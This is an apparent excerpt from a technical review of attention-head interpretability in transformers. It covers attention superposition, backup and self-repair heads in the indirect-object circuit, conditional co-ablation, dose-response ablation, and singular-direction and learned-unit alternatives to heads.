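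ŷ = μ (Σₗ pₗ⁺ yₗ − Σₗ pₗ⁻ yₗ), with pₗ⁺ ∝ exp(ω xₗ·x_q) and pₗ⁻ ∝ exp(−ω xₗ·x_q)

Suppose the examples are x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 0 with y = 0, the new x is 1, and ω is 0.1. The positive head's average is 1.05 and the negative head's is 0.95. Both are close to 1, the plain average of the y values, so neither is very informative about how y depends on x. That information is in the difference between the two averages, which the factor μ magnifies. He et al. proved that the pair approximates one step of gradient descent on the examples, and the pair predicts better than a single head can.

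They then gave the model two tasks at once. Each x had six coordinates. The first task used the first four, and the second used the last four. With four or more heads, the heads formed two groups, and each group solved one task with its own positive and negative heads. With one or two heads, the model learned a single compromise rule that gave more weight to the two coordinates both tasks used.

With three heads, there were too few for two full pairs. The arrangement varied between training runs, and in one of them a head served as the positive head for the first task and the negative head for the second. The model still solved the two tasks as if it had a separate predictor for each. This is superposition by the first definition, since one head takes part in two functions that are each spread over several heads. It meets the stricter definition only if the positive and negative parts count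 as separate computations, which makes four in three heads. (The paper's introduction says that the sharing occurs when tasks outnumber heads, but in this experiment there were more heads than tasks.)

### When only the sum is fixed

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, examines whether heads divide up independent computations even when the model keeps the results separate. In the regression model, heads shared tasks when there were too few heads.

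The study trains transformers on artificial sequences generated by several hidden factors. To predict the next token, the model has to keep an estimate of each factor and update it independently as tokens arrive. An earlier paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), describes a transformer trained on a chain of five hidden processes. During training, the main directions for each process became orthogonal to those for the others, so each process had its own subspace of the residual stream. One might expect each to have its own heads as well.

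The ICML study found that this need not happen. The task determines how much each earlier token should contribute to the estimate of each factor, but that contribution is a sum over heads, and the heads can split that sum in many ways. An invented example with two factors, two heads and two earlier tokens illustrates this. "Gain" here is how strongly a head's OV circuit writes to a factor's subspace.

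| | Attention to tokens 1 and 2 | Gain on factor A | Gain on factor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, first head | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 1, second head | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Network 2, first head | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Network 2, second head | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In both networks, factor A receives 0.8 from the first token and 0.2 from the second, and factor B receives 0.4 and 0.6. The networks compute the same thing, but they divide the work between heads differently. In network 1, each head handles one factor, and its attention pattern shows the update for that factor. In network 2, both heads contribute to both factors, and neither attention pattern resembles either update. A researcher who ablated the first head of network 2 would damage both estimates and might conclude that the factors are linked.

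In the trained transformers, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to implement one factor, and some contributed to several factors. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the eigenvalues of the transition matrices of the process that generated the data.

The study introduces effective subspace attention to recover the computation when heads can't be interpreted individually. This scalar combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write to measure the contribution that reaches one subspace. In the invented example, the corresponding quantity is attention times gain, summed over the heads. It is 0.8 and 0.2 for factor A in both networks, although their heads have nothing in common. In the study's trained models, effective subspace attention matched the computation that theory predicts, even where the individual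 heads looked uninterpretable.

The measure requires knowing the subspaces, which the researchers know here because they designed the data. In a language model, the underlying features and computations are unknown. A head that researchers can't interpret may be polysemantic or part of a distributed circuit, or they may have divided the model into the wrong parts. The study shows that training can produce heads shared by independent computations, but it can't show how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

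### The dispute over real language models

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that attention superposition occurs in real models. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, trains thousands of small heads to replace an attention layer, with each small head writing along a single direction. They report that about 25% of these small heads are spread across several of the model's original heads.

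They also cite heads that perform several functions and heads that researchers have failed to interpret, but neither is evidence that a function is spread over several heads. The case therefore rests mostly on the 25% figure and similar findings from sparse autoencoders, whose features often draw on several heads.

One of their examples shows why such a figure is hard to interpret. In Pythia-160M, they found a unit that performs induction only for the word "you". It is split almost equally between heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, but each head is recognisable as an induction head on its own, so the unit could reflect two heads doing similar work. The unit is also narrow because the method restricts it to one output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods break up functions that need many directions, such as copying. The 25% is a share of the resulting pieces, and a method that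 divided the layer differently could give a different share.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had also reported indirect evidence that functions are spread across heads, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement for the attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. It had 100,000 features, each of which could move information with any weighted combination of a layer's attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often attended between tokens with no apparent relation.

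They called the comparison a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. The comparison would give the same result if a layer contained several similar heads whose outputs add up, because a feature tied to one of them would miss the others' contributions. Many of the features they found did perform induction, and these relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of spreading across layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of both layer 4 and layer 10, and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. Part of this saving may instead arise because both layers compute their values from the same residual stream. Information that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 appears in both sets of values, and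 the joint autoencoder can represent it once. They had also chosen these two layers because they contained the clearest induction heads.

Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, wrote in May 2026 that they suspect some attention functions are spread across heads but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They add that it isn't clear whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a comparison of average accuracy can suggest that spreading is common without identifying any function that is spread.

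### A previous-token rule shared by a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to giving a specific example of a function spread across several heads. They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method that splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which can span all the heads in a layer. In layer 1, head 1 looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but several other heads in the layer also attend strongly to that token.

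One piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together raise the attention scores of recent tokens. Both are active on nearly every token and have substantial weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated pieces of the query matrix one at a time, only removing the one described here had a clear effect, greatly reducing attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

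Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the heads were copies of one another by comparing the parts of the residual stream that their OV circuits read from. These parts overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the heads use the same reading rule to collect different information from the previous token, which would let the layer move more information than a single head could.

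The same piece of the query matrix also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 4 seems to attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. The evidence for this second behaviour comes from attention scores and weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not report testing it by ablation.

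If both accounts are right, one function is spread over several heads that also take part in another function, which fits the definition at the start of this section. It doesn't fit the stricter definition, because Bushnaq and colleagues analysed three behaviours in this layer, which has more than three heads. It also isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues want, because the previous-token behaviour can be seen by looking at head 1 alone.

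### What would settle it

Luger and colleagues say they would be interested in two kinds of finding. One is a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear when a researcher looks at a few heads together. The other is a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which has a different, readable role when strongly active. Researchers have already found a feature for Hebrew text hidden among MLP neurons in this way.

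A researcher who adds together many combinations of heads will find some patterns that look meaningful by chance, so finding such a pattern is not enough to show that the heads share a function. The description of the function would also have to predict the heads' combined behaviour on new text, and interventions would have to rule out other explanations. Removing only the part of each head's output that belongs to the function should stop the function and leave the heads' other behaviours intact. Restoring that part in one head should not restore the whole function, since that would mean the heads were redundant.

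Even that would not satisfy the stricter definition, which requires more functions than heads. Researchers would need to count all the functions of a layer to show this, and Luger and colleagues say the field does not yet know how to break an attention layer down into them.

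## How other components compensate when a head is removed

Ablating a head can leave a prediction unchanged even if the head contributed to it, because another component may be able to do the same job. Mueller and colleagues ground the indirect effect in the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an effect depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. Lewis regarded this dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation.

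### Two heads for one job

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses a standard philosophical example to explain the problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, its breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, her throw preempts his. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw.

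Circuits like those in *A Mathematical Framework* can contain both overdetermination and preemption. Suppose heads A and B can each raise the logit difference from 0 to 2. In overdetermination, both heads write the full signal, and a later component responds no more to two copies than to one. In preemption, B writes nothing while A is working, but replaces all or part of A's contribution when A is removed.

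| Heads left in place (numbers invented) | Both write at once | B is a full backup | B is a partial backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| A only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Five of the six single ablations in this table have no effect, although the two heads together account for the whole 2.0. The columns for simultaneous writing and full backup are identical, so ablation alone can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher also has to look at what B writes on the untouched run.

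Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, single ablations would find A and miss only B, the backup. As the table shows, this holds only if the backup is partial, because with a full backup, ablating A has no effect either. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives an example of full backup, in which a neuron called "Gen" causes another, "Pvt", to fire. If "Gen" is switched off, "Pvt" still fires because a third neuron, "Maj", acts as a backup.

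Partial preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination. A researcher who has found the preempting head can ablate it and look for other heads that have started to matter. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, using more varied prompts, and inserting a component's active output where it is normally inactive. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push a prediction the same way, their effects usually add up, and each component's effect can be measured.

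Compensation also means we can't assume that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head can affect a backup, and the backup can affect the output, even though the output hardly depends on the original head.

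### From pruning to backup heads

Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network so that it takes less compute to run, gave an early reason to suspect redundancy. Michel, Levy and Neubig studied the masking of attention heads in "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (2019). Mueller cites later success in pruning language models without much loss of performance as evidence that redundancy is common. But when a model still scores well after pruning, either the missing parts contributed nothing or other parts may have compensated for them.

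Wang and colleagues found compensation between specific heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. When they ablated the name movers, which copy the correct name to the final position, other heads contributed more to that name. They called these heads backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

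| Direct contribution | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Full logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, although their direct contribution was 2.52. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

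The documented backups provide only about half of the compensation among heads. Their contribution rises by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17. Those other heads include the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit in the intact model but have less effect when the name movers are missing. This weaker suppression may account for some of the other heads' increase.

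In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described compensation between whole layers of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied this kind of compensation, also known as self-repair, and attributed it partly to normalisation. For example, if removing a head shortens the residual stream from 10 to 8, dividing by the new length makes every remaining contribution 25% larger. They attributed another part to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is missing. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

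### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn the idea of looking for newly important heads into a score. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u in the intact model and again after removing S. If z is the vector of logits in the intact model and subscripts show what has been ablated, the score is

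score(u) = M(z_S − z_S,u) − M(z − z_u)

M measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change v, it is

M(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all the logits.

In the invented case of a partial backup, suppose the model chooses between only two words. A logit difference of 2.0 gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Ablating B in the intact model changes nothing. After A is removed, ablating B lowers one logit by 1.5, so M is about 1.5² × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.24, which is B's score. A head that does nothing in either state scores zero. The method subtracts the effect in the intact model so that a head whose effect is large but unchanged also scores zero.

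Gong and colleagues prove that detecting a backup can require removing the primary set. They construct a model in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. No score computed from those quantities in the intact model can distinguish the two, but removing the primary set reveals the difference.

They also relate the score to interactions between components. The interaction between A and B is the effect of removing both, minus their separate effects. For the partial backup, this is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.0 = 1.5. Interactions can involve more components, too. If B compensates only when both A and a third head, C, are missing, tests of B with A or with C find nothing, and the interaction belongs to all three heads. The general result is

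effect of u without S = effect of u in the intact model + all interactions between u and members of S

The sum includes pairs, triples and every larger group. Measuring u's effect in the two states gives the total without testing each group, although it doesn't show which groups matter. On the IOI task, scoring the 141 other heads takes 283 forward passes, not counting the intact baseline. Measuring only pairwise interactions takes 567 passes.

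The method ranked the documented backups well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). The best attribution score from the intact model, a version of attribution patching, reached 0.665, and measuring effects only after the removal reached 0.758. The method's ranking was less accurate at the top, where four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

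The pairwise version reached 0.927, so interactions among three or more heads added little here. The exact effect measure wasn't essential either, since taking the same difference between two states with attribution patching gave 0.938.

These real backups were also easier to detect than the one in the proof. With nothing removed, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by attention from the final position to the correct name reached 0.96. Both methods require some knowledge of the name movers, but they show that the intact model contains a good deal of evidence about which heads are backups.

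Gong and colleagues checked that the result depended on which heads they removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of only about 0.40. Because the backups were originally identified by ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues also built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on that set.

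To test whether the backups' response protects the prediction, one experiment removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their intact-model outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. The response of these heads therefore accounts for some of the repair.

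Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The score agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests involving four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete induction circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of them, it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

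### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component which appears to compensate was already responding, in the intact model, to the signal that ablation removes. In their view, ablation shows that response at a different signal strength and does not switch on dormant components.

In the main experiments, four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. One or two MLP neurons in each model, called the core, carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The experiments vary the core's signal and measure how later components respond.

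Let a be the core's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the core to a value v corresponds to the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 at the core's normal activation, a, −1 at the partner's activation, a′, and 0 at the midpoint, where the core no longer distinguishes the two statements. If a is 5 and a′ is 1, setting the core to zero gives a dose of −1.5. If a is 3.5 and a′ is 2.5, it gives a dose of −6. A conventional ablation can therefore be mild on one pair of prompts and extreme on another, without the experimenter choosing either dose.

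At each dose, they replace a later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core receives the mirrored dose. The amount by which this lowers the answer's logit margin is the component's contribution, E. A positive contribution supports the correct answer, and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is the fixed slope relating the component's contribution to the core's signal. The fit uses separate values of "own" for true and false statements. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive γ is a relay.

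A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B shows how a fixed response to the core's signal can look like repair. On true statements, its fitted line is −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose of that signal. The neuron opposes the correct answer by 1.06 at the normal dose and by only 0.33 at a dose of 0. Deleting the signal would therefore produce an apparent gain of 0.73, even though the slope would not change. The behaviour partly survives, so self-repair as defined in this report still occurs. Ahmad and colleagues dispute only the claim that the model recruits a component to produce it.

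The 81 later directions that the core could affect were single neurons, output channels of heads, and singular directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Among those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though this ratio comes from a sample chosen for readable links to words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 to within a median of 9% of each direction's range.

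The evidence favours a smooth response over an exactly linear one. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at intermediate doses with about a quarter of a straight line's squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty, and a quadratic curve did better still. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a line captures the main trend. The responses flatten out beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't cover many of the doses that zero ablation produces.

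For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers in layer 9 as the core and made each pair of prompts by swapping the two names. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Four of those seven were among the eight documented backups. Head 7 of layer 10, the copy suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest.

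Three of the ten heads did not qualify. Two documented backups, heads 1 and 6 of layer 10, had slopes too close to zero. The third, head 10 of layer 11, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the copy suppression head. The count of seven depends somewhat on the analysis. All ten heads qualified with a different reference, but two of the seven did not when Ahmad and colleagues left out the normal dose.

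Calling backups "counterweights" can mislead. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, not that it opposes the correct name. If "own" is 0.4 and γ is −0.2, the head contributes 0.2 normally and 0.4 at a dose of 0. The backups fit this pattern, since they already supported the correct name in the intact model. The copy suppression head instead lowers that name's logit, and lowers it less after the removal.

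Conditional co-ablation gives higher scores to heads whose effect grows in size, so a suppressor whose effect shrinks towards zero gets a negative score. The method can find backups but will tend to miss repair that comes from weaker suppression.

The account has so far been tested on true-or-false answers and one small circuit, always at a single output position. It may not hold for longer generated text, or for components that are hard to interpret.

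### Removing retrieval heads one at a time

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of repair separately. They also used the IOI task and ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. They began with the heads that contributed most and added more to the set one by one. At each step, they divided the result as follows:

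H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. If nothing else responded to the ablation, H would equal D.

As the first ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M, the net contribution of the other components rose and copy suppression fell almost to zero. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components, so neither source explains the whole effect.

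The balance varied even within one model family. For six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues aimed for a similar loss of direct contribution and measured the response on 2,000 new prompts:

| Model | Lost contribution (D) | Weaker suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
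| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the three smaller models, other components more than compensated for the loss, so the logit differences rose slightly. The total effect alone might therefore suggest that the retrieval heads interfered with the task. In the three larger models, other components compensated for between about a third and a half of the loss. On this task, ablation understates a head's direct contribution by less in the larger models, but still substantially.

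One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Copy suppression lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Other heads still compensate in the larger models, even though their net contribution changes little. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads of Pythia-12B at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.878 instead of 0.581. They suggest that opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel in the total, but they haven't tested this.

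Normalisation usually contributed little to the repair in these models, and its role was also limited in the other two studies. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation scale fixed, the backups retained about 81% of their increase in effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily at the sizes in between. They also masked half of the eligible heads. Repair declined with model size when the masks included many important retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the masks were random. A small model's tolerance of pruning is therefore poor evidence that a larger model will tolerate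 it too. Gupta and colleagues tested one templated task and deliberately left the copy suppression heads intact, whereas ordinary compression might damage them.

### Telling a fixed response from a switch

Two measurements, one with a name mover intact and one without it, can't decide between the accounts of backup heads. An invented example shows what further measurements could add:

| Dose of the name mover's signal | Head with a fixed slope | Head that switches on |
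|---|---|---|
| 1.5, stronger than normal | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, normal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two heads contribute the same amount at 1 and −1, and only the doses in between, or above 1, distinguish them.

Gong and colleagues' data include a test of this kind. They reduced the name movers' output in steps of 25% and measured how much also ablating a backup lowered the logit difference. The drop grew from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases suggest that the backup's effect grows at a constant rate rather than switching on at a threshold. But the figures are averages over heads and prompts, and many switches with different thresholds can average out to a straight line. Curves for single heads on single prompts would better distinguish the two possibilities.

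Gong and colleagues present head 6 of layer 10 as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head. The results don't contradict each other, because the interventions and measurements differ. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two of them, left the third free to respond, and measured the head's total effect. Applying both measurements to this head under the same intervention would be a good test of whether the disagreement is real.

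Compensation also depends on the route the signal takes. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads. Copy suppression weakened, but the backup heads no longer increased their contribution. This suggests that suppressors respond to the retrieved name, while backups respond to wider changes in the model. A fixed slope could still describe a response that travels through several components, but it wouldn't then describe a single connection between two heads.

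The most direct test would be to raise the name movers' signal above normal. Ahmad and colleagues' doses stop at the normal value, and Gong and colleagues' partial removals range from there down to zero. A slight increase should reduce a backup's contribution if the backup has a fixed negative slope, but leave it unchanged if the backup responds only when the signal drops below normal. The increase would have to be small, since the responses flatten at extreme doses in the other direction and may do so here too.

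## Alternatives to the whole head as the unit of analysis

Researchers who find the head too coarse have proposed smaller units. Some are already present in a head's weights, and others come from training a second network to imitate the layer. The difficulties with heads suggest four requirements for a better unit. It should have one function, so that the effect of changing it has one interpretation. It should be faithful to the model's computation, meaning that a layer's units add up to its output. Researchers should be able to list the units and search through them. Finally, a short description of a unit should be enough to predict what it does across ordinary text, including text not used to write the description.

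Luger and colleagues expect the ideal unit to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps with a different number of dimensions. They suspect that the line width head would become three units, one for each behaviour, while the answer selection head would become a single unit with many dimensions. By this standard, a unit smaller than a head is better only where the head combines unrelated functions.

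### Singular directions

The singular value decomposition described earlier splits a head's OV matrix into simple operations, each with a reading direction and a writing direction. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with at most 64 operations each, so it has at most 9,216 operations, a quarter of its number of MLP neurons. The decomposition needs no training. For a given attention pattern, the operations add up exactly to the head's output, and a researcher can delete one by setting its strength to zero. Decomposing the QK matrices in the same way gives up to 9,216 more pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair for queries and the other for keys.

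The singular directions of a head's weight matrix need not each have one meaning. Suppose a head copies everything in a 64-dimensional subspace with equal strength. Its singular values are then all equal, and any 64 perpendicular directions in the subspace are an equally valid decomposition. The software's choice among these sets carries no information about the model. Even when the singular values differ, the decomposition only allows perpendicular directions, and the model's features need not be perpendicular.

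Researchers can label an OV direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens it favours. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this method on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The list describes what the direction writes but not whether the model depends on it. For example, Ahmad and colleagues selected directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, but some of these had no effect on the models' true-or-false answers.

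In *Beyond Components*, the researchers measured how many directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed the matrices of every head and MLP layer and gave each direction a mask m between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP directions, a mask of 1 keeps the signal from the original prompt and a mask of 0 substitutes the signal from a contrasting prompt, much like activation patching on a single direction. For QK directions, a mask of 0 deletes the direction. Training chose the masks that minimise

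KL(p ‖ pₘ) + λ Σₖ mₖ

Here p is the original model's prediction and pₘ is the masked model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term penalises every direction kept, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full and masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
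| Choosing a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |

The paper calls the effect of pruning on the last two tasks minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33 on numbers. On the other two tasks, a small share of the directions preserves most of the behaviour. The chosen directions also reproduced the model's predictions better than the directions with the largest singular values did, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance.

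The same study examined head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers. One of its directions separates names from action words, with average values of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, with values of 5.2 for the first "Kevin" in one example and 2.1 for the second. A third responds almost only to the first token of the text. The researchers interpret these as independent computations in one head. But all three are QK directions and could serve a single rule, which is to attend to a name that has just been introduced and otherwise to the first token. Being able to interpret each direction therefore doesn't show that they have separate functions.

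The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as causally relevant subroutines. But they do have causal evidence on the pronoun task, where changing the strength of "he" and "she" directions reversed the model's choice every time.

### When a singular direction matches a feature

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) provide some of the missing justification for QK matrices. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while training an attention head to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the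 head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

They attribute this to two pressures. Learning to respond only to the right pair pulls the head's strongest singular vectors towards that pair. The features the head uses also become orthogonal to the others, because this reduces the model's errors in reconstructing its input.

They also prove that if the features are fixed and the head should respond to a single pair, its singular vector on each side is the feature corrected for overlap with all the other features. Suppose there are only two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond to A. The singular vector points along (1, −0.75). Its dot product with A is 1 and with B is 0, so it detects A without interference from B, but its cosine similarity to A is only 0.8. A singular vector can therefore detect a feature well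 even if it differs from the direction the model uses to store that feature. When the researchers made the toy model's features as unevenly spread as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity still exceeded 0.75.

In real models nobody knows the features in advance, so the researchers tested a consequence. If singular vectors match features, a few pairs of them should account for a head's attention to a token. In Pythia-160M on the indirect object task, one to four pairs were typically enough by the end of training. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, a few pairs were no longer enough. The result favours the alignment account, but it is indirect and covers only where heads attend. Most of the theory also assumes that a head responds to fewer features than it has dimensions. When the toy head had to handle more, some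 features had to share directions.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tried to describe singular directions on a large scale. They took the three strongest query, key and value directions of all 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and had a language model describe each from the text that activated it most. They then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted activation on other text, where random guessing would score 0.143 and a perfect description would score 1.

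One head in layer 11 had a query direction for festivals (0.96) and a matching key direction for months, holidays and seasonal events (1.00). Deleting this pair weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". The same head had a second pair, for phrases such as "from" followed by a place (0.85) and for abbreviations such as "Inc", "NY" and "TX" (0.67). A single label for the whole head would have left out one of these pairs.

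Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that some of these have functions too abstract to describe in words, and say that a direction may have several meanings or share one with other directions. They also do not treat high scores as proof, because earlier work found that the same procedure produces plausible descriptions of random directions. The three strongest directions may also be the wrong sample, since Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention in Pythia often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values.

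A list of what activates a head also leaves out what keeps it from attending. Franco and Crovella observed that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend. Their 2024 tracing method, however, followed only the positive terms, and only in cases where a head puts at least half its attention on one token.

### Learned units and the attention pattern

The other approach is to train a second network that has far more units than the layer has dimensions, only a few of which are active at each token. Luger and colleagues compare three such methods. In all of them, each unit writes along one fixed direction. In principle, the units can therefore separate the functions of a polysemantic head, because the head writes them in different directions, and recover a function spread over several heads, because the heads' contributions add up to one direction.

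A sparse autoencoder on attention outputs takes as input what the heads have already computed. A researcher can divide the activation of one of its features into contributions from each head and each earlier position, which shows where the information came from. Explaining why the heads attended to those positions still requires analyzing the heads themselves.

A multi-token transcoder is trained to reproduce a whole attention layer's output from its input, but it reuses the attention patterns that the original heads computed. Each unit multiplies these patterns by its own factors and adds them. If one head gives a token a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, a unit with factors of 1 and 0.5 moves information from that token with a weight of 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement layer with this design and asked readers to treat their results as preliminary. A unit can combine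 several heads, but the patterns it mixes remain unexplained.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) computes new attention patterns from learned queries and keys. He et al. argue that this helps in analysing functions spread over several heads, because a unit then has a single pattern instead of one for each head. However, that pattern may not exist anywhere in the original model.

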